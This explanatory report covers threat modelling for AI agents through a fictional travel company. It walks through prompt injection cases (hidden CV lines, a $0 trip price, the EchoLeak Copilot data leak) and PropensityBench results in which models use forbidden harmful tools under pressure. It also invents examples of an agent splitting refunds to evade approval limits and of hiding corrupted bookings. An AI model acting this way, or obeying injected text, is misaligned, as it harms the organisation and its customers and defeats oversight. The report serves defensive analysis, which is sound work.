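# Threat modelling for deployed AI agents: ranking adversaries by how likely they are to cause real effects

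## AI agents, their tools and the purpose of a threat model

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by choosing and calling tools over several steps. A tool is a function the agent can call to read from or act on another system, such as one that searches the web, sends an email or issues a refund. A deployment is one organisation's running set of agents, with their tools, permissions, inputs and users. Threat modelling means working out in advance what could harm a system, who or what would cause the harm and how, and what to do first.

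Security engineers were modelling threats to ordinary software long before agents existed. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) collated the answers to a US government consultation on agent security and found wide agreement that the old principles still hold but need adapting. Much of the adaptation concerns how a language model handles text.

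### How an agent works

A language model by itself only produces text. *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines an agent system as at least one generative model plus "scaffolding software that equips the model with tools". The model writes a request to use a tool, and the scaffolding, which is ordinary code, carries it out.

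Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, walks through the cycle for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. For an agent that answers email, the same cycle would go like this:

1. The software assembles a prompt. It contains the developer's standing instructions, the task, and a list of tools, each with a name, a description in plain language and the parameters it takes.
2. The software sends the prompt to the model. The model returns either a final answer or a request for a tool call, for instance to fetch the newest message in the inbox.
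3. If the model has requested a tool call, the software runs it and appends the output (here, the text of the email) to the prompt.
4. The software sends the longer prompt back to the model. The cycle repeats until the model returns a final answer.

Each new prompt contains all of the previous one, at least until the conversation grows so long that the software replaces it with a summary. So the email from step 3 stays alongside the developer's instructions and the tool list for the rest of the task. An agent with a refund tool can call it at every step of every task, even tasks unrelated to refunds, and Bolin notes that a single request can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

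Either the tool or the code around it has to enforce any firm limits on what the tool may do. Codex confines its own command-line tool to a sandbox, a closed-off area of the machine. The sandbox doesn't cover tools that a user connects from outside servers, and Bolin writes that these have to enforce their own restrictions.

### Instructions, data and prompt injection

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025), David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explained why it works by contrasting it with an older attack. In SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Developers can prevent this with a parameterised query, which passes the visitor's text to the database separately from the command so that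 the database never executes it.

A language model receives its prompt as one sequence of tokens (word fragments encoded as numbers) and predicts the next token, and nothing in that operation distinguishes a command from a document. David C gives the example of a recruitment system that asks a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a line in their CV telling the model to approve them for interview, and the model may treat that line as an instruction.

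Developers try to add the missing distinction by labelling each part of the prompt with a role, such as system, user or tool, and training the model to give some roles more authority than others. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) examined models' internal activations to see whether the labels work. They wrapped identical passages of neutral web text in five different role labels, then trained a simple classifier to tell from the activations which label a passage carried. Since the passages were the same, the classifier could only learn the effect of the label.

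They then ran the classifier on a short conversation about gardening. On average, it gave passages of the model's own reasoning an 85% probability of being reasoning when the labels were right, 83% without labels, and 85% when the labels marked the whole conversation as the user's text. In that test, the classifier's output depended on how the text sounded and hardly at all on the labels.

The same signal also correlated with failures. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the classifier detected the least confusion about roles to 70% where it detected the most. Another experiment suggests that style is a cause, not just a correlate. When Ye and colleagues reworded injected text to remove its characteristic style but keep its argument, its success rate fell from 61% to 10%.

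How well a model separates instructions from data is a matter of degree, and researchers can measure it. *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (2024) formally defines this separation for single-turn models. *ASIDE* (2025) describes a test built on 9,160 pairs of an instruction and an input. The tester inserts an unrelated instruction into one part or the other. A model scores well if it follows the inserted instruction when it appears among the instructions and ignores it when it appears in the data.

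David C doubts that anyone will ever close the gap completely. OpenAI partly agrees. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved*, the company calls deterministic guarantees "challenging" but is optimistic that fast detection and countermeasures can greatly reduce the risk. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that early models often obeyed blunt commands planted in a web page and that newer models do so less. The most effective attacks now look like social engineering, with a plausible business reason attached to each request. A defender can hope for a low success rate but should not assume it will be zero.

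An injection is direct when the attacker talks to the agent. Tenable's *Microsoft Copilot Studio Security Risk* describes how researchers at the security company built a trip-booking agent and, writing as a customer, got it to change the price of a trip from $1,000 to $0. The agent's permission to edit records also covered the price field. Petri's *Researchers Discover Major Data-Leak Risk in Microsoft Copilot Studio AI Agents* explains that this was a proof of concept with dummy customer data. It shows that such an attack is possible, but not how often anyone carries one out.

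An injection is indirect when the attacker leaves text in something the agent will read, as the job candidate did. The attacker needs no access to the agent. NIST's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* uses the term "agent hijacking" for such attacks. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), co-written with cyber security agencies in the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, gives the example of an agent that monitors an inbox, reads a phishing email written for software and downloads malware.

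David C suggests that designers think of the model as a "confused deputy", a component with high privileges that someone with low privileges can manipulate into using them. He argues that the impact of an injection is then the worst that could happen if the attacker had direct access to the agent's tools. He also cites a rule of thumb from an online exchange between the developers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's level. For example, an agent reading a stranger's email shouldn't have access to the payment system, because the stranger wouldn't be given that access.

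### What a threat model is for

No Starch Press' *AI Threats*, a textbook chapter, describes the usual steps in threat modelling: defining the system's boundaries, identifying the assets (anything of value worth protecting), mapping how data moves, and listing the threats. It says a good threat model also identifies which attacks are most likely and most damaging for the particular organisation. A start-up that rents access to a model should have a different list from a multinational that sells AI products to regulated clients.

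Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* recommends starting with assets before considering attacks. These assets include customer data, users' trust and the integrity of an agent's actions. This order forces a team to decide early what the system must never do.

The assets need protection from threat sources, which are any people, groups or conditions that could cause harm. An adversary is a threat source that intends harm. The wider term is necessary because Microsoft asks teams to model accidents as well as attacks, and NIST includes among the risks of agents models that behave harmfully even though nobody has tampered with them. For example, a customer who lies to get a refund is an adversary, but a billing agent that misreads an invoice and refunds the wrong party is only a threat source.

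Security teams draw a data flow diagram of the system to find the routes. It shows components as shapes and the movement of data as arrows between them. In the agent from the earlier example, one arrow would run from the inbox to the prompt, another from the prompt to the model, and another from the model's request to the email system. The diagram shows every place where somebody else's text enters the system, but it doesn't show motives.

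A trust boundary is a line on that diagram, usually dashed, where data or requests pass between parts that the organisation trusts to different degrees. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of attacks on agents, puts one such line where outside content enters the model's context and another where the model's output reaches the tools. The line at the tools may be the more useful one to guard because, as lecture slides from UT Austin point out, trusted instructions and untrusted data end up in the same context. Once a hostile email is in the prompt, no boundary is left inside the model to stop it. The two lines correspond to what OpenAI's engineers call a source (a way to influence the agent) and a sink (a capability that is dangerous in the wrong context), both of which an attacker needs.

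An attack tree works backwards from its root, which is the adversary's goal, such as making the company pay a refund it doesn't owe. The branches are alternative ways of reaching that goal, and each divides into the steps it requires, some of which must all succeed together. Dehghantanha draws a related diagram, a causal threat graph, which runs forwards from the attacker's first foothold to the damage. Each link is labelled with the technique the attacker uses and the conditions it depends on, and the graph marks the links that a control (any measure that blocks, limits or reveals an attack or an error) could cut. Both diagrams show attack paths, the sequences of steps from an adversary's first contact with the deployment to the effect. Neither usually shows how often attackers try each path, so one that criminals try every day looks the same as one that nobody will ever try.

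### An invented example: the booking company

Our example is a fictional company that sells travel bookings and runs five agents.

| Agent | What it reads | Who can write that content | Needs the refund tool? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support | Customer email | Anyone with an email account | No |
| Research | The web | Anyone who publishes a page | No |
| Billing | Supplier invoices | Suppliers, or someone posing as one | Yes |
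| Coding | Public issues (bug reports and requests) and software packages | Anyone who files an issue or publishes a package | No |
| Reporting | The internal database only | No outsider directly | No |

All five agents can call the refund tool, although only the billing agent needs it. The Australian Signals Directorate and its co-authors warn that real organisations often grant permissions too broadly at the design stage. They describe a hypothetical procurement agent that gets wide access to finance systems, email and contracts "to reduce friction". In another of their scenarios, an attacker gets in through a scheduling component attached to a customer support agent, then moves to the agents that handle billing and refunds.

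OpenAI's engineers compare a support agent to a human employee who can hand out refunds and gift cards. An employer expects some customers to mislead that employee and uses other systems to cap how much the employee can give out. The booking company could do the same, or it could take the tool away from the agents that don't need it. But it also has other agents, tools and concerns, and limited staff time, so it has to decide which threats to address first.

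### Three ways to put threats in order

One option is to rank effects by severity, meaning how bad they would be if they happened, regardless of how likely they are. Microsoft argues for this because a behaviour that occurs once in a million interactions can occur thousands of times a day in a global service, and because multiplying a high impact by a low likelihood gives false comfort. But thousands of occurrences a day at that rate implies billions of daily interactions, and at that volume the behaviour is no longer unlikely. It would also rank high if effects were ordered by how often they occur. The case for ranking by severity seems stronger for harms so grave that even one occurrence is unacceptable.

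Another option is to rank adversaries by what the agent's permissions allow. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners write that an agent's privileges "directly determine the level of risk they can introduce". An organisation can look its permissions up, whereas it has to estimate almost everything else. However, permissions limit how much harm is possible without showing whether anyone will cause harm close to that limit. In this report, "structural possibility" means that permissions and connections allow an attack path, whether or not anyone uses it. The same agencies tell operators to carry out "realistic threat modelling", which suggests that they don't regard a permissions list as enough.

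The remaining option is to rank threat sources by how often each is likely to produce an operational effect, meaning an actual unwanted change in the organisation's data, money, services or decisions. This requires estimates of how often people try and how often they succeed, and those estimates can be poor. Published rating methods differ a good deal in how they combine likelihood with severity.

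The three rankings could easily differ at the booking company. Ranking by worst case might put first an attacker who publishes a malicious software package for the coding agent to pick up, because bad code in the booking system could stop the whole business. Ranking by permission to issue refunds gives no order, since all five agents have that permission. Ranking by likelihood would probably start with customers who invent a grievance and ask the support agent for a refund, which takes no technical skill. The reporting agent is harder to rank. It can issue refunds but has no reason to, and no outsider writes directly to anything it reads, so the company has to decide how much that unused permission should count against threats it expects to meet every week.

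## Listing the threat sources: outsiders, insiders and the agent itself

The booking company needs a list of the people and conditions that might cause an effect before it can rank threats by likelihood. A list written from memory would probably contain whatever was in the news that month. The US government and Intel each offer a more orderly way to start. Both methods are older than AI agents, so the company also has to work out where its own agents belong.

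### Adversaries and other threat sources

NIST's *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (2012) defines an adversary as any person, group, organisation or government that "conducts or has the intent to conduct detrimental activities". It defines a threat source more broadly, as either an intent and a method aimed at a weakness, or a situation and a method that may trigger the weakness by accident. For a working list, it is simpler to name whoever or whatever is behind the intent or situation, such as a customer, a supplier or a failing server.

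The guide sorts threat sources into four types. The examples here come from the booking company.

| Type | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | Hostile attacks by individuals, groups, organisations or states | A customer lies to the support agent to get a refund |
| Accidental | Mistakes that people make in their ordinary work | A member of staff gives an agent the wrong permissions |
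| Structural | Failures of equipment or software that the organisation controls | The payment system times out and the billing agent pays an invoice twice |
| Environmental | Disasters and outages that the organisation doesn't control | A power cut takes the booking system offline during a wave of cancellations |

("Structural" in this table means that something broke. It has nothing to do with structural possibility, where everything works and the permissions merely allow an attack path.)

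The type of threat source determines what an assessor should record next. For an adversary, NIST asks about capability (skill and resources), intent (what the adversary wants) and targeting (how deliberately they have chosen this organisation). Sources of the other types, such as a power cut, have no intent or target, so the assessor records the range of effects, meaning how much of the system the event would affect.

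The booking company would get a poor list of threat sources if it considered only capability. A state-backed group is far more capable than a customer with a grievance, but the customer already has a booking, a reason to write and a sum of money in mind. Few intelligence services have a reason to single out a small travel firm, though some might want to know where a particular traveller is going.

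Several sources can produce the same event, but it helps to list them separately because a defence may address only some of them. NIST gives the example of a server that goes offline, which could result from a flood of hostile traffic, a malicious administrator, an administrator's mistake, a hardware fault or a power failure. At the booking company, a refund could reach the wrong account because a customer lied, an employee stole, or the billing agent misread an invoice. A cap on refunds would limit the loss in all three cases, but training the model to resist injected instructions would not prevent the misread invoice.

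Adversaries also react to controls, which NIST calls threat shifting. An adversary who meets a safeguard may delay the attack or choose another target. If the company blocks refunds by email, some dishonest customers will try the phone. An agent that misreads invoices by accident won't look for a way around a new check. This is perhaps the best practical reason to keep intent in the definition, because an estimate of how often accidents happen can remain accurate after a new control is added, while an estimate of attacks may not.

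The billing agent's misreading doesn't fit neatly into the 2012 types. It is a software failure, which would make it structural, but it looks much more like a clerk's mistake, and nothing is broken that a repair could fix.

### Intel's library of attackers

Intel's security staff found that people in the same meeting meant different things by "spy" or "hacker". Casey (2007), in *Threat Agent Library Helps Identify Information Security Risks*, also complains of a "TV news effect", where defending against the most publicised attackers takes a disproportionate share of a limited budget. His team responded by building a library of 22 archetypes. He calls them "threat agents", but all of them are types of people, not AI agents.

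Eight attributes define each archetype:

- intent (hostile or not)
- access (inside or outside the company)
- outcome (what the person hopes to achieve, such as theft or embarrassment)
- limits (how far the person will break the law)
- resources (from a lone individual up to a government)
- skill
- objective (whether to copy, take, damage or destroy the asset)
- visibility (whether the person hides the attack, their identity or both)

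The "mobster", for example, is an outsider with expert skill and an organisation's resources who ignores the law and wants to take things. Three of the archetypes mean no harm: an untrained employee who makes mistakes, a partner firm that mishandles confidential data, and a reckless employee who knowingly bypasses a safeguard to save time.

Casey recommends choosing archetypes by their attributes before looking at their names, because names bring preconceptions. An assessor asks what someone would need to harm a given asset and keeps the archetypes that fit. Intel rated the current threat from each archetype on a scale from low to high and reviewed the ratings every six months. Some ratings were matters of judgement, but Intel sometimes had good numbers for untrained employees because the help desk had kept records of their errors.

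The library became the starting point of a fuller method, Threat Agent Risk Assessment (TARA), which Intel had developed by 2009. Intel's *Prioritizing Information Security Risks with Threat Agent Risk Assessment* (2010) gives its purpose as reducing an immense number of possible attacks to "only those exposures most likely to occur". An attacker stays on the list if their objectives are reasonably attainable and could cause losses that Intel would find unsatisfactory. CIO Wiki's *Threat Agent Risk Assessment (TARA)* sets out six steps, which in plain terms are:

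1. Rate the current threat from every archetype.
2. Pick out those that exceed the level of risk the organisation accepts, for the project in hand.
3. Work out what those people want, from their motives and capabilities.
4. Identify the methods they would probably use.
5. Compare those methods with the weaknesses that no control covers. The overlaps are the likely exposures, which the assessor ranks by the severity of their consequences.
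6. Direct money and staff at the exposures near the top.

Likelihood is a filter here, and severity then sets the order. Suppose a false refund claim of $40 arrives every day and a theft of $1 million is plausible once in 50 years. If both pass the filter, the theft ranks first. It would also rank first by expected loss, at $20,000 a year against $14,600 if every claim succeeded. With claims of $60, the refund fraud would have the higher expected loss, but step 5 would still put the theft first. A company that wants to rank threat sources by effect rate can use the first four steps unchanged but has to replace the ranking in the fifth.

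Motive was missing from the original library. Casey (2015), in *Understanding Cyberthreat Motivations to Improve Defense*, explains that his team had assumed the defence would be the same whether an attacker wanted money or fame, until using TARA changed their minds. Attackers who want money tend to take what they can easily turn into cash, while those who want notoriety ignore anything that nobody would see. Motive also affects how long attackers persist. A spy with a cause may work quietly for years, whereas a vandal acts conspicuously and loses interest.

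The 2015 list has ten motives, including personal financial gain, disgruntlement, ideology, coercion and "accidental", which covers people who meant well. Casey separates an organisation's motive from that of the person working for it. The organisation's motive largely determines the target, while the person's motive shapes the harmful act. He suggests that earlier predictions may have failed because they overlooked this distinction.

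Intel's published evidence for this method concerns speed. One manufacturing group estimated in 2007 that the library had cut assessment time by 30%, and the 2015 paper advertises a 60% saving in risk management time. Neither figure shows whether people who fit the archetypes that assessors set aside stayed away. Motive also predicts behaviour less reliably for some people than for others, and Casey writes that a disgruntled person's actions are very difficult to predict. The method seems most useful for making a team write down why it excluded an archetype, so that the team can notice when the reason stops being true.

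### Seven threat sources for the booking company

Following Casey's advice, the company begins with what it could lose through its agents: money that the refund tool can pay out, records of who is travelling where, and a booking system that has to keep running. Getting at the money takes no technical skill, but getting at the booking system through the coding agent takes a lot.

This removes some of Intel's archetypes. Terrorists, anarchists and radical activists work mainly through violence and property damage, which threaten the office rather than the agents. A competitor might want to see the company's supplier prices, but the company judges that they aren't worth the legal risk to the competitor, and records that reason. It then merges archetypes that would use the same route in and adds one entry for the agents themselves, which leaves seven threat sources.

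| Threat source | Motive | Way in |
|---|---|---|
| Dishonest customer | A refund they aren't owed | Email to the support agent |
| Web-page author | Money or attention | Text on a page that the research agent reads |
| Supplier, or someone posing as one | Payment for work not done, or at a higher price | An invoice to the billing agent |
| Author of a malicious package | Passwords to sell, or control of many companies' systems at once | A software package that the coding agent installs |
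| Employee | Money, a grievance, or haste | Their own access to prompts, settings and data |
| State-backed group | Information about particular travellers | Any of the above, or a stolen staff account |
| Plain agent error | None | The tools the agent already has |

Dehghantanha's survey of attacks on agents provides a check on the list because it classifies adversaries by their position relative to the system. Its five classes are an outside attacker with no special access, a provider of content that the agent reads, a supply-chain attacker who tampers with components, an insider or developer, and an outside service that an attacker has taken over. The customer, the page author, the package author and the employee each match a class directly.

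The supplier row covers two kinds of adversary. A genuine supplier who pads an invoice is providing dishonest content, while a thief who controls the supplier's real email account belongs to the class of services under an attacker's control. The thief's invoice would come from an address that the billing agent has good reason to trust. The company keeps both adversaries in one row because both attacks arrive as an invoice, but it should later estimate separately how often each adversary tries.

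The state-backed group doesn't fit any single class because the company has defined it by who it is, whereas most of the other rows describe a position. A state-backed group could publish the malicious package or bribe the employee, and the company would then count one attempt in two rows. The company could avoid this by putting an attempt in the state row only when it depends on resources or patience that the other sources lack. An ordinary malicious package from a state would then stay in the package row.

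The customer is targeting the booking company specifically. The package author probably hasn't heard of it, and has published a package in the hope that thousands of coding agents and developers will install it. Being small and obscure protects a company from attackers who choose their victims, but does little against indiscriminate ones.

The employee's row also mixes adversaries with people who mean no harm. An employee who changes the support agent's instructions so that it refunds a friend is an adversary, but one who removes an approval step because it slows everybody down is Casey's reckless employee, and could easily be more common. Different records would also reveal them, because an honest shortcut often appears openly in a change log.

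### Hard cases

Suppose a security researcher emails the support agent and tries to talk it into an undeserved refund. If the company hired the researcher, this is a test and the researcher isn't a threat source in any useful sense. If it didn't, the definitions differ on whether the researcher counts. A definition that requires intent to harm excludes the researcher, who intends none. NIST's wording covers anyone who conducts detrimental activities *or* intends to, and a real refund from a live account is detrimental whatever the researcher planned to do next. Casey's "hostile" category covers people who set out to use the company's assets inappropriately, which would probably include the researcher too.

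The label matters mainly because it affects the counts. A researcher may send 200 variations of an attack in an afternoon, tell the company about the one that worked and return the money. If the company counts these as 200 attempts by dishonest customers, it will overestimate how often customers try to cheat. The researchers who got an AI travel agent to price a trip at $0 avoided this problem by building their own agent and filling it with dummy data.

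A prankster is easier to place, because somebody who tricks the support agent into writing an insulting poem about the company and posts the result wants the company to look foolish. Intel's library calls this type the cyber vandal, who breaks into things for the thrill or for prestige among peers. The harm may be slight, which makes the threat less severe, but the prankster is still an adversary.

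The hardest of these cases is a website owner who plants instructions to keep agents away, perhaps to protect paid content or save on server costs. A hidden line that tells agents to leave the page has the form of a prompt injection, but the research agent loses only one page that the owner didn't want it to read, which is hard to call harm to the company. If the line tells agents to abandon their task and delete their notes, the company loses an afternoon's work, and the owner intended something close to damage.

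The company can't interview the owner, so the most practical approach is to judge by what the instruction would make an agent do. An instruction that affects only the owner's own site suggests a threat source that isn't an adversary, while one that reaches into the company's data or tools suggests an adversary. The page author stays on the list in both cases, because an agent might obey either kind of instruction. Since some hidden instructions aren't adversarial, a count of web pages containing them shouldn't be treated as a count of attacks.

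### When the agent itself is the source

When an agent obeys an injected instruction, the threat source is whoever wrote the instruction, and the agent is the "confused deputy" that carries it out. The agent becomes a source when the harmful step comes from its own handling of a task. That can happen in several ways, which Intel's human archetypes describe rather well.

An *error* occurs when the agent tries to do what it was told but gets it wrong, as the untrained employee does. For example, the billing agent reads "credit" as "debit" and pays a supplier who owes the company money.

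*Overreach* is when the agent pursues its task beyond its authorised scope, like the reckless employee. Suppose the support agent may refund up to $100 without approval and has instructions to settle every complaint by the end of the day. It understands the task, but splits a $300 refund into three payments of $100 to get round the approval limit.

An agent does deliberate harm when harm is its aim, as it is for a disgruntled employee. An example would be an agent that corrupted bookings when no task called for it and hid the changes.

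To tell error, overreach and deliberate harm apart, an investigator can ask whether the action was within the agent's authority, whether the agent had been told the limits of that authority, and whether the action helped with the task. Paying a misread invoice may be within the agent's authority. The split refund was outside it, and the agent's instructions included the approval rule, but the refund did serve the task. Deliberate harm becomes the better explanation only when the harm serves no assigned task, and even then a bizarre error may fit the facts. The same payment can look like error or overreach depending on whether the limit was in the prompt, so the company needs to keep the prompt as well as the payment record.

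This assumes that somebody has written the limits down. Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues (2026), in *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*, report on a three-day workshop in Valencia in March 2026, where 30 experts discussed the risks of agents. They argue that without explicit boundaries on what an agent may do, an organisation can't tell when the agent has deviated or decide who was at fault. They also want "breach" to cover harmful behaviour that breaks no security rule, such as discriminatory outcomes or manipulation. If the support agent gave refunds more readily to customers who write fluent English, that would count as a breach even if nobody had attacked it and every payment was within the limit. The workshop produced expert judgement and no measurements, so it supports adding this kind of harm to the list but gives no indication of how often to expect it.

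### From a test result to a rate

The company will also want to know how often overreach happens, and testing seems the obvious way to find out. In an invented example, a tester gives an agent 100 practice tasks and records 20 unsanctioned actions, all in 10 of the runs. The share of runs with an unsanctioned action is therefore 10%. Counting each action as a separate failure would suggest 20%, but the actions cluster, so the share of runs is the safer number to use. With only 100 runs, its 95% confidence interval would be about 6% to 17%, assuming the runs were independent.

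The booking company shouldn't put even 10% straight into its estimates, because "unsanctioned" means only that nobody had permitted the action, not that it had an operational effect. If an agent probes a website outside its task but changes nothing and takes no data, the episode belongs in the attempt rate, not the effect rate. The company would also have to find out whether the tester had turned off any safeguard that the company keeps on, and compare the test's tasks with its own. A test of hacking skill, for instance, tells the agent to attack something, which none of the company's agents is told to do.

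Failures may not be independent in a deployment either, because copies of a model can go wrong together. If the booking company's five agents run on the same model, the company shouldn't assume that a second agent reviewing the first one's work will avoid the same mistakes.

Other organisations' agents could also overreach. If one broke into the booking system, it would be an outsider, and if one published a malicious package, the company might be unable to tell it from a human author. The list therefore doesn't need a new row for other organisations' agents, but the company can't assume that every attacker has a human motive such as money.

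### Testing what an agent would do under pressure

*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) provokes overreach under controlled conditions. It gives models tools with dangerous powers and records which ones they choose, in order to separate what a model would do from what it can do. The tools are simulated, so no real damage is possible.

Each scenario gives an agent a task and two tools that would both complete it, one safe and one harmful. The instructions state that the tools achieve the same result, explicitly warn against using the harmful one, and describe the bad consequences of doing so. Every valid call to the safe tool then returns an error message that attributes the failure to the system behind the tool, not to the agent. The agent can keep trying, give up, or use the harmful tool against its orders.

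Sehwag and colleagues then add six kinds of pressure: too little time, too little money, too few resources, the prospect of gaining power, a threat to the agent's survival, and cues about whether anyone is evaluating it. They wrote 979 scenarios in cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical security and self-proliferation (a model copying or modifying itself without permission). Running each scenario under each kind of pressure gives 5,874 tasks. The PropensityScore summarises how readily a model chose the harmful tool.

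Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest score under pressure, at 79.0%, and OpenAI's o3 had the lowest propensity of the models the paper singles out. Scores were much lower without pressure and rose as pressure increased.

The tools' names mattered too. One harmful tool's name began with "force_privilege_escalation". When the researchers gave harmful tools innocuous names such as "enable_direct_log_access_mode", the score of OpenAI's o4-mini rose from 15.8% to 59.3%, although the tools' functions and warnings hadn't changed. The paper attributes this to the model reacting more to alarming words than to consequences.

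It would be a mistake to read 79% as the share of ordinary tasks in which an agent will do something forbidden. The experiment guarantees a situation that may be rare in a deployment, where the approved route is closed, a forbidden one is open and somebody is pressing for a result. It also tests high-risk domains, and the models date from 2025. A company that wants to use the score has to multiply it by how often the situation arises:

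expected harmful choices a year = tasks a year × share of tasks with the situation × chance of the harmful choice in that situation

Suppose an agent does 10,000 tasks a year and the situation arises in one task in 1,000, an invented rate. That gives 10 occasions a year. A 79% chance of a harmful choice on each occasion would mean about 8 harmful choices a year, and a 15.8% chance would mean between 1 and 2. The two estimates differ fivefold, but the invented rate could be wrong by a factor of a hundred. No benchmark can correct it, because the true rate depends on how reliable the company's own tools are and what else the agent can call when they fail.

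The artificial part of the design is arguably realistic, since tools do time out and managers do write "urgent" in instructions. The booking company has unintentionally set up something similar. If the support agent's tool for changing a booking fails while a customer is demanding a solution, the agent still has the refund tool, and a full refund would end the conversation. The agent may or may not issue one, but the company can count how often its booking tool fails.

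Sehwag and colleagues assume in their threat model that the agent isn't inherently malicious and is trying to complete its task. Their scores therefore measure overreach and provide little evidence about error or deliberate harm. The booking company can reasonably keep plain agent error as the seventh entry and record overreach beneath it, since both come through the same tools and would appear in the same logs. Deliberate harm by the agent can stay on the list without a number, because an invented number would look like evidence, and omitting the entry would make it harder to notice if the evidence changed.

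## Operational effect and theoretical severity

The booking company now has to find out which of its seven threat sources are likely to cause real effects. Researchers often report successful attacks on agents, but "successful" may mean that a model repeated a planted phrase or that money left an account. Before using such a report, the company has to decide at what point an attack counts as successful.

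### From hostile text to loss

Suppose people email the support agent an ordinary question with a hidden instruction to refund a $180 booking. The attack has to pass through six stages. The counts below are invented and cover 1,000 of these emails over a year.

| Stage | What happens at the booking company | Emails that get this far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Hostile text is present | The email arrives at the mail server | 1,000 |
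| 2. The agent reads it | The spam filter misses it and the software adds it to the prompt | 600 |
| 3. The agent obeys | The model sets out to issue the refund | 60 |
| 4. The agent makes a tool call | The model requests the refund tool with a valid booking number | 45 |
| 5. The call takes effect | The payment system accepts the request and pays | 9 |
| 6. The organisation loses something | The company fails to get the money back | 6 |

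The operational effect occurs at stage 5, when the company's money moves. Stage 6 determines how much each effect costs. Here nine effects cost $1,080 in total, or $120 each on average. Recovering more of the payments would lower the average cost but not the number of effects.

The attempt rate is 600 a year, because an attempt counts once it reaches the agent. The success probability, the chance that one attempt ends in an operational effect given the controls in place, is 9 in 600, or 1.5%. Multiplying the two gives the effect rate, nine a year. A tester who put the same text straight into the prompt and stopped at stage 3 could truthfully report a success rate of 10%. If the company applied that figure to all 1,000 emails, it would expect 100 false refunds a year.

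Published results reach different stages. A count of web pages that contain hidden instructions reaches only stage 1. The pressure tests by Sehwag and colleagues could not go past stage 4, because the harmful tools were simulated. A test in which researchers got an AI travel agent to price a trip at $0 reached stage 5, but only with dummy data.

VulnCheck, a company that sells data on which software flaws attackers use, runs deliberately vulnerable machines as decoys, which it calls canaries. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) describes attackers who broke into them through flaws in Langflow, a tool for building AI workflows, then collected passwords and installed software that mines cryptocurrency. Attacks on decoys are much better evidence than a laboratory demonstration that attackers are attempting this, but they don't show what an ordinary company would have lost.

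### EchoLeak and other hard cases

Aim Security's researchers found a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search a user's emails and files, and named it EchoLeak. Its number in CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), the public catalogue of flaws in software products, is CVE-2025-32711. Positive Technologies' *Microsoft · M365 Copilot · CVE-2025-32711* gives the sequence:

1. The attacker sends the victim an email containing hidden instructions.
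2. The victim later asks Copilot for help with some routine task.
3. Copilot retrieves the email along with other material and follows the instructions, which tell it to gather internal data.
4. Copilot places the data in a link, which carries it to the attacker's server.

Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’*, calls EchoLeak an extended variant of an attack already seen in a dozen products, in which data leaks when the user clicks a link. EchoLeak needed no click, although the victim did have to ask Copilot something first.

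No malicious use of EchoLeak is known. Microsoft told Fortune (2025) that it had fixed the flaw and that no customers were affected. The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* (2025) also reported no evidence of malicious use. The flaw's entry in the vulnerability database GCVE (2025) includes an assessment by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), dated three days after publication, that lists exploitation as "none". Much of this probably relies on Microsoft's word, but Microsoft ran the service and was best placed to check. EchoLeak is therefore good evidence that an email can make an assistant leak data, but it does not count as an operational effect.

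The 36 refund requests in the table that failed at the payment system were blocked tool calls, so none of them was an operational effect. They still belong in the records because only one control stopped them. The company should treat the time staff spent investigating them as part of running its defences. Otherwise every attack it catches would count as an effect, and better detection would make the company look less safe.

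Suppose the reporting agent tells a manager that bookings at a partner hotel have fallen by 40% when they have risen, and the manager ends the contract. The false report changed a company decision even though no tool call changed anything. The effect occurs only when the manager acts, so checking the figure first would prevent it. Such cases don't appear in tool logs, and the manager might have ended the contract anyway, so the company will almost certainly undercount them.

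The security non-profit OWASP describes an attack that makes an agent call a resource-hungry tool repeatedly. Each call may be authorised and harmless, but together they run up a large computing bill. The company could count a runaway task as one effect, regardless of the number of calls, once spending passes a preset limit. Without a limit, an attack would look like a busy week. Agent error could produce the same bill, so the company would have to find out why the loop began before assigning it to a threat source.

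### What a CVSS score contains

EchoLeak got a very high severity score despite having no known victims. The score comes from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates flaws from 0 to 10 and which the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST) maintains. Sophos' *Prioritizing patching* lists the questions behind the base score in version 4.0. Five concern the difficulty of the attack:

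- whether the attacker can strike over a network or needs to be closer
- how complex the attack is
- whether it depends on particular conditions in the target
- what privileges the attacker needs beforehand
- whether a user has to do something

Six of the base metrics in FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* measure damage to confidentiality, integrity and availability, both in the vulnerable system and in other systems connected to it. According to the specification, the base score stays constant over time and assumes "the reasonable worst-case impact" across the environments where people use the product.

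CVSS's publishers warn against reading the score as a probability or an expected loss. FIRST's *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023) has a section headed "CVSS Base Score (CVSS-B) Measures Severity, not Risk". *Vulnerability Metrics*, from NIST's National Vulnerability Database, contains the same warning.

Microsoft and NVD judged EchoLeak's severity differently under the older CVSS version 3.1. Microsoft scored it 9.3 (critical), while NVD scored it 7.5 (high). Both agreed that the attack works over a network, is easy, and needs no privileges or user action. They disagreed on whether the damage extends beyond the vulnerable component and whether the attacker can alter data as well as read it, neither of which depends on how many people would try the attack.

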